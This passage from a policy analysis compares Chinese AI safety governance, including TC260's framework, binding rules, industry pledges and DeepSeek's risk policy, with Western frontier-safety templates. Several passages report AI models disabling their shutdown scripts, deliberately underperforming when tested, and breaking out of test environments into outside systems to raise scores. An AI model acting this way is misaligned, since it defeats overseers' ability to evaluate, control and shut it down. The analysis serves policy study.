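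By 2026 TC260 was describing similar behaviour as a present flaw. It lists models that deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions, with examples from industry reports. Some models disabled the script meant to shut them down. Some deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. Others broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last example closely resembles the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. These cases also weaken TC260's earlier advice on one-click shutdown, which is of limited use against a model that can disable it.

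Version 3.0 treats cyberattacks as a separate group of risks. TC260 expects unskilled attackers to launch complex attacks using instructions in ordinary language, and it expects defences based on fixed rules to fall behind. It also considers agents that attack systems on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

TC260 added an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. According to the South Korean commentator 조, under the appendix an organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a human approve high-risk operations, and cancel the agent's credentials when it is retired. 조 compares this to managing staff, and argues that China regulates what AI does while Americans worry about how powerful a model is.

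Permissions are easier to check than capability thresholds. An inspector can check whether an agent had access to a database, whereas experts may disagree for months about whether a model could help build a weapon. But permissions work only if the model stays within them, and TC260's own examples include models that exceeded their permissions.

### Grades of risk

Version 2.0 introduced risk grades based on how intelligent an AI system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. At first sight, these grades resemble the risk tiers in the EU Code. TC260 kept the same factors in version 3.0, under which safeguards should match the grade. 조 reports that there are now five grades.

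A tier in the EU Code depends on what a model can do. Under the Chinese system, a very capable model in a small private trial could receive a lower grade than a weaker one used in thousands of hospitals. This approach makes sense for medical errors, which multiply with the number of patients, but not for a model that could help design a pathogen, because a single user may be enough to cause serious harm. The grades also rank risks by seriousness but do not necessarily set a point at which a developer must stop.

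Sheehan and Singer call the system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard. If that standard tied the top grade to tests of dangerous abilities and barred release until the developer had reduced the risk, it would work much like a capability threshold.

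Version 1.0 came closer to the template's usual trigger. TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and requiring them to have safeguards from design through maintenance, but it never gave a number for the threshold. In version 3.0, TC260 promises only to "actively study" shared norms on limits for catastrophic risks, which suggests it doesn't think such norms exist yet.

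TC260 also wants more testing. In version 1.0, it advised developers to test their models regularly, define the purpose and scope of each test beforehand, and write detailed reports with plans for improvement. It did not say which results should delay a release. In version 2.0, it called for a national AI safety assessment system. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, whose research institute helped draft version 3.0, said the current plan is for companies to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to review them and carry out spot checks.

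On paper, this is more outside scrutiny than the Seoul commitments require. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, which also helped with the drafting, told 央广网 (China National Radio's website) that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. If basic security tests are still missing, reliable tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are probably some way off.

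### The binding rules

China's main binding rules for generative AI apply to services that companies offer to the public. The CAC's Interim Measures of August 2023 cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the provider must register its model and pass a security assessment before release. It must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

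A national standard of April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details. The provider must document that it obtained and annotated its training data properly and has a sound plan for monitoring the service. It must also show that the model poses none of 31 security risks. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Zhang and colleagues describe both steps as conditions for offering a model to the public.

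The standard also sets numerical thresholds for these tests. China therefore has limits set in advance and, in effect, a duty to hold back a model that fails, both of which South Korea's Article 32 lacks. The Chinese state sets these limits, whereas the template leaves them to the company. But the standard's 31 risks concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation mainly targets content and security harms, and does less to prevent catastrophes.

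Providers must also label AI-generated content. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risks and overseeing AI security. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the policy requires developers to become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Its official title describes it as "implementation opinions", so its force probably depends on the standards that follow.

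### A model that helps with a pathogen

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model that could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus. The developer plans to offer the model as a public chatbot and let anyone download its weights. The table shows what the developer would be expected to do under each layer of Chinese policy.

| Layer | Who acts | What they do | Whether it would reveal the danger |
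|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Governance Framework (advice) | Developer and provider | Keep weapons data out of training, test the model, trace its use | Only if the developer chooses to test for it |
| Interim Measures and GB/T 45654-2025 | Provider of the public chatbot | Register, document training data, pass tests on 31 risks | Probably not |
| Labelling rules | Provider | Mark output as AI-generated | No |
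| Cybersecurity Law | Authorities | Monitor and assess AI risks | Only if they look for it |
| Emergency response guidelines of 2025 (advice) | Provider | Monitor inputs and outputs, respond according to severity | Possibly, after release |

A regulator could probably treat instructions for making a virus as illegal content. The developer might then train the model to refuse questions about viruses, and it could pass its assessment. But it would still have the knowledge, and someone who downloaded it could remove the refusals. A content test measures what a model normally answers, while evaluations under the EU Code must measure what a realistic attacker could get out of it. The Code would also require the developer to set a limit for biological risk in advance and to hold the model back if the risk was unacceptable.

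The gap is wider for a model kept for internal research. The Interim Measures do not cover such a model, and the South Korean and Japanese rules might not either. A terrorist could still obtain the model if someone stole its weights.

The Chinese government could intervene anyway. Zhang and colleagues describe how, in early 2026, central regulators quickly restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of data security concerns. The restriction did not depend on a capability threshold. Broad state powers can make up for missing rules if officials learn of a danger in time, but a developer that has never tested whether its model can help users create dangerous pathogens cannot warn officials of that danger.

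### China on the nine points

| | Safety Governance Framework (advice) | Binding rules and the standard applied with them | Compared with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Any AI, graded by intelligence, use and scale | Public services that could influence opinion | No separate tier for frontier models |
| 2. Named catastrophic risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Not among the main subjects of the tests | Present in the advice |
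| 3. Limits set in advance | Risk grades; no capability thresholds | Thresholds for the 31 security risks | Missing for catastrophic risks |
| 4. Written framework | Test reports and internal procedures | Records on data and monitoring | Partial; no published safety framework |
| 5. Model evaluation | By companies, third parties and regulators | Security assessment before release | Partial; different risks |
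| 6. Incident reporting | "Promptly", to the authorities | Yes | Present, for a wider range of incidents |
| 7. Duty to halt | Circuit breakers and rollback | No public launch without passing | Missing for catastrophic risks |
| 8. Outside scrutiny | Verification and spot checks | State assessment | Present, led by the state |
| 9. Penalties | None | Refusal of registration | Stronger than in Japan, for other risks |

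Without the second row, China's binding rules would look more like the template than South Korea's do. They require a company to test its model before release against limits set in advance by someone else, and the company cannot launch a public service if the model fails. The rules differ from the template in what the tests cover. A test for politically unacceptable answers doesn't show whether a model can find a flaw in a power grid's software, although the regulator could use the same procedure to test for both.

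### The case for convergence

The main evidence for convergence is that Chinese officials are paying more attention to catastrophic risks. In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 of the framework as an attempt to prepare for large-scale risks before they emerge. They cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considers the discussion of extreme risks one of its most important additions. Government-linked researchers have also started testing for some of these risks. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported that two of fifteen Chinese code-writing models were high risk, partly because of how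 often they helped non-professionals produce complete attack code.

Sheehan and Singer argue that China's experts recognize many of the dangers the Western template addresses, and that standards offer a quick route from recognizing a danger to regulating it. They don't claim that China has adopted the template, and they write that China still gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

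The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, contains the clearest Chinese-linked endorsement of the template's central idea. Zeng Yi of Renmin University led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and contributors included experts from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax.

The report divides frontier risks into five areas:

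- misuse and crime
- false or misleading information
- failures of critical systems
- gradual harm to society and to people's abilities
- catastrophic and existential risks.

It finds that the first three already cause harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. It therefore recommends quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, long-term monitoring for slow ones, and routine oversight for most others. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it says developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with "capability thresholds set in advance", and keep ways for humans to take over, reduce the system's functions, return to an earlier version or shut it down.

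The report defines frontier AI by capabilities rather than by a fixed threshold for training compute or parameters, because the danger also depends on a model's tools and permissions. This is consistent with the template, since the Seoul commitments also define frontier models by capabilities. It also avoids South Korea's problem of a compute threshold that models may pass without triggering any duties. But a company near the frontier can dispute whether a rule applies to it, and a regulator can't settle the dispute with a calculation.

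The World Internet Conference report is limited evidence of Chinese policy because it states that it doesn't represent the position of any person, institution or country. It recommends keeping the option to shut a system down, which is weaker than promising to stop when a model crosses a threshold. Its survey of existing frameworks attributes capability thresholds to companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but describes China's framework by its three classes of risk and its rules for agents, without mentioning capability thresholds.

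### The case for a separate design

Supporters of the separate-design view point to what the Chinese state enforces. Sheehan and Singer themselves consider control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules and don't expect that to change. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published a list of six AI risks. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, the first was the threat to political security from deepfakes, rumours and hostile propaganda. The others, in order, were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopolies, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. The list had no separate items for help with biological weapons or models that escape human control.

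The framework covers much more than the template. 조 points out that version 3.0 includes ideological security, cultural diversity and carbon limits, and that its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. It also classifies foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. 조 considers this the most notable provision, though TC260 had already made the same point in version 1.0.

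A longer list of risks is weak evidence against convergence. A government can worry about both propaganda and pathogens, and the EU Code includes manipulation among its four named risks. The difference in who makes the decisions is stronger evidence. Under the template, the company writes its own safety framework and chooses its limits, and outsiders check whether it keeps to them. In China, the state writes the standard and decides whether a service can launch. The Standard reports that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated, and that it relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

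This arrangement would remain even if China's framework covered every danger on the template's list. One advantage is that a company under commercial pressure can't lower a limit the state has set. But officials usually know less than developers about a new model, and a fixed test can quickly go out of date. The template avoids these problems by having the developer work out what could go wrong with its own model and justify the answer.

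Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told The Standard that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritise them differently. China's safety framework supports his point about agreement, and its binding rules support his point about differences. Neither supports the claim that China has adopted the template, because no Chinese rule requires a developer to set limits for catastrophic risks or to stop when a model reaches them.

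### Proposals to add the missing parts

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want China to add these parts. They use the term "frontier safety policies" for safety frameworks built around capability thresholds. They concluded that China had a good foundation in its registration system, standards and emergency planning, but that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development "remain underdeveloped".

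Their proposal would change the existing registration process in two places. Providers already keep records on their training data and monitoring plans. To these they would add a safety policy that sets several capability thresholds above the current model's level and describes the safeguards they would introduce at each one. They would also have to test the model for catastrophic risks as part of the security assessment they already undergo. Regulators could let companies choose the thresholds, as California does, or set some themselves.

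In the pathogen example, the developer would have to test its model for biological risks before registering the chatbot. If the model crossed a threshold, the developer would also have to introduce the promised safeguards before registering. The proposal would not automatically cover a model kept for internal use, because the registration requirement applies to public services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future national AI law could place the duty on developers directly.

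They argue that safety policies suit China because Chinese emergency law already divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and the policies would belong to the first two stages. That shows the template is compatible with Chinese institutions, but almost any safety measure would fit under "prevention". They also describe an "emerging global convergence" around such policies. The convergence is incomplete, since they recommend that China mandate these policies, which would be unnecessary if its rules already included them.

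A Chinese model for the thresholds already exists. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. One red line concerns making harmful biological agents easier to obtain. If a model crosses a red line, its developer may have to restrict further development or release. The framework is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to run the laboratory's tests.

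TC260 has also considered catastrophic risks in earlier work on standards. In a February 2024 draft of its security requirements for generative AI, it told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a precedent. It could also weaken their argument, because the 31 risk categories in the standard that TC260 issued in April 2025 mainly concern other harms.

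Two projects could change whether China's framework belongs to the template. A Chinese foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Tse believes would be the first in the world. A standard that covered only identities, permissions and human approval would give legal force to China's own design. If it also required developers to test what their agents could do without those controls, and to hold back any that failed, it would make the central part of the template binding for agents.

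## Whether Asian companies follow the template without a law

No rule in South Korea, Japan or China makes a developer set limits for catastrophic risks in advance, or stop when a model reaches them. Several Asian companies promised to do both when they signed the voluntary Seoul commitments. Most of them have not even published a safety framework, which was the easiest part of that promise. In December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that never signed, published a policy much closer to the template than anything the Chinese signatories are known to have produced.

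### The five East Asian signatories

Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments. Two are South Korean, three are Chinese and none is Japanese. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American organisation that tests AI models, records which of them have published a safety framework. In December 2025 it showed the following for the five East Asian companies:

| Company | Country | Safety framework |
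|---|---|---|
| Naver | South Korea | Published |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Only for on-device AI |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | China | None |
| MiniMax | China | None |
| 01.AI | China | None |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve policies, including Naver's. These policies set out how a developer will evaluate its models for severe risks and reduce those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and internal accountability. METR doesn't endorse the policies it lists, so the listing shows that Naver kept its promise to publish, but not how strict Naver's limits are. By publishing, Naver did more than Article 32 requires.

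Samsung's document covers AI that runs on a phone or another device, and METR doesn't count it as a framework for severe risks. The lack of such a framework may do little harm, because a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to be near the frontier. But if Samsung didn't expect to build frontier models, it is unclear why it signed a promise about them.

Zhang and colleagues reported that eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies. METR's list gives the same totals. The others without a framework include IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. An earlier copy of METR's list showed nine companies without one, and only Nvidia has since left that group. These counts could have changed during 2026, although Zhang and colleagues gave the same figures when their paper appeared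 in June.

Four of the five East Asian signatories had not published a framework, compared with four of the other fifteen. MiniMax has a partial excuse for missing the original deadline. MLex (2025) reported that the UK government made MiniMax's signature public only three days before the Paris summit, when the frameworks were due. But MiniMax still had not published one ten months later, and the excuse doesn't apply to Zhipu, which had signed at the Seoul summit.

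None of the five was on the European Commission's list of EU Code signatories in September 2026. IBM and Mistral were on it, so they have at least promised to give the AI Office a framework for any qualifying model they place on the EU market. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have made no such promise to any European regulator.

### The Chinese industry pledge

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, compared the pledge with the Seoul commitments and suggested that the overlap might offer an informal route to international ground rules.

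The two texts are closest on testing. The Seoul signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment, and before and during training "as appropriate". The Chinese companies promised to assess safety before they release a model or service and to keep testing it throughout its life. The Chinese clause is more specific in the translation that Zhang and colleagues quote, because it names security assessments, red teaming and "alignment checks", which presumably test whether a model behaves as its developers intended.

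The Chinese and Seoul commitments differ on what happens after a bad result, though they look similar. The Chinese companies promised mechanisms for managing "security vulnerabilities and other risks", with timely repairs. The Seoul signatories promised explicit processes for a model whose risks reach a threshold. A vulnerability is a fault that a developer can repair. But a model that can guide someone through making a virus may be working as designed, and a promise of timely repairs doesn't settle whether the developer should release it.

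The clauses that Zhang and colleagues quote contain no thresholds, no promise to hold a model back and no deadline for publishing a framework. The pledge, which companies wrote, therefore has the same gaps as Article 32 of South Korea's AI law.

The signatories updated the pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It now asks them to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues suggest may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five more companies joined in this second round, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent.

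### Two Chinese frameworks

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their framework in the same month as the updated pledge. DeepSeek posted a summary of its systemic risk policy on 3 December 2026. The table compares them on the template's most important points.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Include cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
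| Limits set in advance | Yellow lines and red lines | Three tiers, measured against other developers' models, and red lines |
| Tests | Forecasts before training, tests before release, monitoring afterwards | Assessment in each risk area; for open release, tests without the service's safeguards |
| At the limit | More safeguards and oversight at a yellow line; possible limits on development or release at a red one | Committee approval, and no release if the risk is unacceptable |

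The laboratory's framework is more specific about methods. Under it, developers should predict a model's abilities before training, using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources spent on training it. Zhang and colleagues report that it prescribes two existing sets of test questions for biological risk, WMDP-Bio on hazardous knowledge and LAB-Bench on laboratory research. Such questions are cheap to run, and their results are easy to compare across models. They are weaker evidence of what a novice could do with the model's help, so Zhang and colleagues also suggest trials that measure how much a model helps people beyond other available tools.

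The laboratory has also published results from its own risk tests. But it is a research institute, and it wrote the framework as an example for commercial developers. The framework's quality is weak evidence about Chinese industry until companies use it.

DeepSeek is a commercial developer with some of the most popular open models in the world, so its policy is stronger evidence. Its four risks are nearly the four in the EU Code. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), each unreleased model goes into one of three tiers:

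- L1: the model is less capable in the relevant area than the strongest open-weight model, meaning the strongest that anyone can download. DeepSeek can release it after the usual safety assessment.
- L2: the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but is below the frontier. DeepSeek must analyse the red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from a new ethics committee.
- L3: the model matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the remaining risk is below the red lines by a sufficient margin, and it must keep a written record of the reasons.

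Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek classifies a model separately for each risk, so a model with mediocre overall scores could still reach L3 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek also approves access through its own website separately from publishing the weights. Before it publishes weights, it tests the model with the online service's protections switched off, because a downloaded copy doesn't include them. This test is at least designed to find dangerous knowledge that China's content tests could miss.

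The weak point is that the tiers depend on what other companies have released. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 60 on some measure of hacking ability, the strongest open model scores 50 and the best closed model scores 80. The DeepSeek model is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 even though it hasn't changed. The company can then release it after an ordinary assessment.

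DeepSeek could reply that holding the model back would then achieve little, since a criminal would download the competitor's instead. The exemption from the EU Code's security commitment rests on similar reasoning. The argument is reasonable for any one company, but if every developer of open models followed it, they would all scrutinize their models only as much as the least careful developer does.

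The red lines are supposed to prevent this for stronger models, but DeepSeek decides where they lie. The company said they rest on expert judgement in fields without a consensus, according to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. People whose work depends on releasing a profitable model would therefore help decide whether to release it, as they do at most American developers.

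As reported, the policy also controls release more than development, whereas the Seoul promise to halt covers both. A DeepSeek model that failed the test for publishing weights could still be offered on the company's website if it passed a separate test for website access. This distinction makes sense for misuse, because the company can monitor its own servers for suspicious requests. It would not help much against loss of control, which can begin inside the developer's own systems.

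DeepSeek has not yet said that it will withhold any particular model. If this policy had come from one of the three Chinese Seoul signatories, it would probably count as a published safety framework, though one with vague thresholds and no commitment to stop training.

### What companies did in 2026

Chinese developers changed some of their models before any of the three signatories had a framework to follow. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Zhipu reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights in August. Moonshot AI reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, and Tencent did the same with Hy4 in early November. Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the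 weights.

Zhipu's caution is the most informative of these cases because the company took some of the steps a framework would have required, even though it had not published the one it promised in Seoul. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* described the launch as a staged release.

The later cases are harder to call voluntary. On 16 October the commerce ministry published a draft rule that would restrict or ban the export of 40 technologies, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and could restrict the overseas use of models that officials consider "world-leading". Anyone abroad can download an open model, so a developer that publishes weights is in effect exporting them. A company that expected the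 rule to pass had good reason to weaken its model first. Alibaba may also have had a commercial reason to withhold its weights, since customers who can't download a model have to pay for access to it.

If the ministry adopts the draft, China will have a binding rule that, unlike its chatbot rules, is triggered by what a model can do. The state would set the limit, which would apply to exports. Concordia AI doesn't think the controls would end open-weight releases.

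Removing offensive material from the training data has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because users of an open model can't restore the missing knowledge just by stripping out the refusals. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese security company Fangcun AI, called this approach a good balance between cost and effectiveness. But outsiders need test results from before and after the removal to know how much ability remains, and a skilled attacker could retrain an open model on the missing material.

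Outside tests in 2026 were less reassuring than the companies' announcements. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Unlike OpenAI's agents, it didn't attack other organisations, but the researchers found that it lacked cybersecurity safeguards. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks, how is China* reported in September that Moonshot was conducting a review after researchers got Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

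### Published tests and independent ratings

Chinese developers seldom publish safety results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine had results by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm accepted tests of harmful output, privacy and jailbreak resistance as well as tests of dangerous capabilities, so its standard was not especially high.

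The percentage exaggerates the problem somewhat. It covers a period that starts years before the Seoul commitments, and it counts a minor release as much as a flagship. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers, which have published safety reports for some of their major models. Its more damaging finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

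A survey by Concordia AI, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber ability but kept the results private. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which rated two of fifteen Chinese models high risk in 2025, had tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that most of the academy's results are anonymous. Regulators may know which two models were rated high risk, but a hospital choosing a model can't find out.

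The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an independent rating by a group that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, to xAI from the United States and to Mistral from France. The grades did not closely match what the companies had promised. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments and had no public policy at the time. Mistral had signed them but, by METR's count, had not published a framework. xAI had signed them, published a framework and accepted the safety chapter of the EU Code.

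### What a missing document proves

A missing framework proves that a Seoul signatory broke its promise to publish one. It is much weaker evidence that the company doesn't test its models or set limits on them, because a company can do both privately. DeepSeek, for example, has run tests that it didn't publish.

The same problem affects American companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They turned eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions, and a company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

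The eleven companies may have protected their weights without disclosing it, since a company might well keep its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept a promise without leaving public evidence. They still think it fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the promises were public and the companies claim to value transparency.

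Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised in the Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks, so not publishing them breaks that promise. Alibaba and Tencent did not sign the commitments, so they have broken no such promise, but their silence still leaves outsiders without evidence.

Publishing a framework also doesn't prove that a company follows it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) examined five American signatories that had published frameworks. Relying on the companies' own survey answers, it judged that two had substantially implemented theirs. It found that a third was still doing so and couldn't determine whether the other two had. Companies can also change their frameworks. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first framework in 2023, removed its commitment to pause development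 if its safety measures were inadequate.

DeepSeek's next frontier model will be the first real test of the company's policy, but outsiders may not learn much from it. If DeepSeek withholds the weights, the reason could be caution, an export rule or a wish to protect revenue. If it publishes them, the record explaining why the model was safe enough is internal.

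## Where the similarities come from

Rules in two countries can look alike for three reasons. One government may have copied the other. Both may have drawn on the same source, such as an international code or the existing practices of large developers. Or each may have faced the same problem and reached a similar answer independently.

| Explanation | Timing | Odd shared details | Reasons drafters give |
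|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The foreign rule comes first | Arbitrary numbers, unusual items or mistakes match | They cite the foreign rule |
| Common source | Both rules follow an earlier text | Both match the earlier text | They cite international norms or industry practice |
| Separate invention | Either rule can come first | Only the features that the problem demands match | They cite problems at home |

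Specific details are usually the most useful evidence of where a similarity comes from. Almost any rule for a dangerous product would include a risk assessment, so finding one in two laws is weak evidence. A matching compute threshold is stronger evidence, although regulators like powers of ten and only a few such values were plausible. Officials' explanations deserve some suspicion, because a government may want to sound original to voters and conventional to trading partners. At the January 2026 briefing that The Korea Herald covered, South Korean officials described the same duties as both a world first and a global consensus.

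### The drafting of Article 32

The Seoul summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, about a week before South Korea's newly elected National Assembly began its term. Members of that assembly introduced all nineteen bills that went into the AI Basic Act, so the summit could have influenced all of them. Mok (2026) argues in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* that hosting the summit gave the country the "AI safety bug" and that politicians felt they had to act quickly.

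The summit did have one traceable effect. The government used it to make its plan for an AI safety institute official, according to 유, 노 and colleagues at a South Korean software policy institute. Two early bills provided for a safety institute, and Article 12 of the act establishes it.

The frontier duty is harder to trace. By the end of October 2024 the assembly had eleven AI bills before it, which the lawyers' association Minbyun and three other civil society groups compared in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024). Only two contained anything like Article 32. Jeong Jeom-sig, of the party then in government, proposed a safety duty for generative AI. Kim Woo-young, of the opposition, wanted companies with high-risk foundation models to report on their training data, safety evaluation results and cybersecurity. Kim's bill was closer to the template than Article 32, which mentions neither evaluations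 nor cybersecurity, but the bill also kept a principle of allowing new products first and regulating them later. If the summit had persuaded the assembly that frontier models needed their own rules, more of the bills would probably have included them.

The four groups wanted a safety duty for all general-purpose AI above "a certain standard", and they cited the EU AI Act and the 2023 US executive order as models. The final act includes a similar duty for the largest systems. The groups probably didn't write that clause, because the assembly ignored most of their other demands, including bans on some uses of AI and rights for the people it affects. But their paper shows that South Koreans were discussing both foreign models two months before the act passed.

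The compute trigger entered the text sometime before the final vote on 26 December. Shin & Kim count 19 bills merged into the law, with five from the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides. The trigger could have come from one of the eight bills that the groups hadn't compared, or from the committee that combined the bills. In *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval*, written on 26 November just after the committee approved its draft, Yoo (2024) expected the law to leave out high-performance foundation models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

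Yoo may have been wrong, since the committee hadn't published the details. But the prediction fits the ministry's later claim that no existing model meets the criteria. Lawmakers may have wanted a duty that applied to future models but not to the products of 2024.

Frontier safety doesn't seem to have caused much argument after that. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* describes disagreements in mid-December about the law's scope, copyright in training data and a new power to investigate companies.

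### Where 10^26 came from

The act refers to systems above a computation threshold but leaves the figure to the enforcement decree. Drafters looking abroad in 2024 would have found two figures, the EU's 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the US government about models above that level. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported in September 2024 that California might soon attach stricter duties to the 10^26 figure.

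The governor of California vetoed that bill the same month, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Neither American rule was in force when the South Korean ministry released its first draft decree, which ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) dates to 8 September 2025. The draft already used the 10^26 figure, according to comments on it by CCIA, the American technology trade group. California's governor signed the state's current frontier law, which also uses 10^26, three weeks after the draft's release. The ministry therefore chose its figure before that law existed, although it could have taken it from the bill or the revoked federal order.

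The Ministry of Science and ICT explained its choice of threshold in November, in the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It had considered advances in technology and regulatory trends overseas, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". An annex listed the EU's figure beside California's. Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* described the threshold as a synthesis of the two, but the ministry had taken the higher figure.

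ABC News gave the American threshold in operations "per second", which measures a computer's speed rather than the total work done in training. The English version of the ministry's announcement contains the same mistake, but this error is so common that it is very weak evidence of copying.

Copying is still the best explanation for the figure, and a fairly secure one, because the American figure came first, the two match exactly and the ministry cited it. The ministry didn't explain why it preferred the American figure to the European one, but it promised "the minimum necessary requirements" in its announcement, and the American threshold is higher, so it covers fewer companies. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister who issued the draft, had suggested a minimal set of standards when he was still director of LG's AI research institute, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law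 held in National Assembly* (2024).

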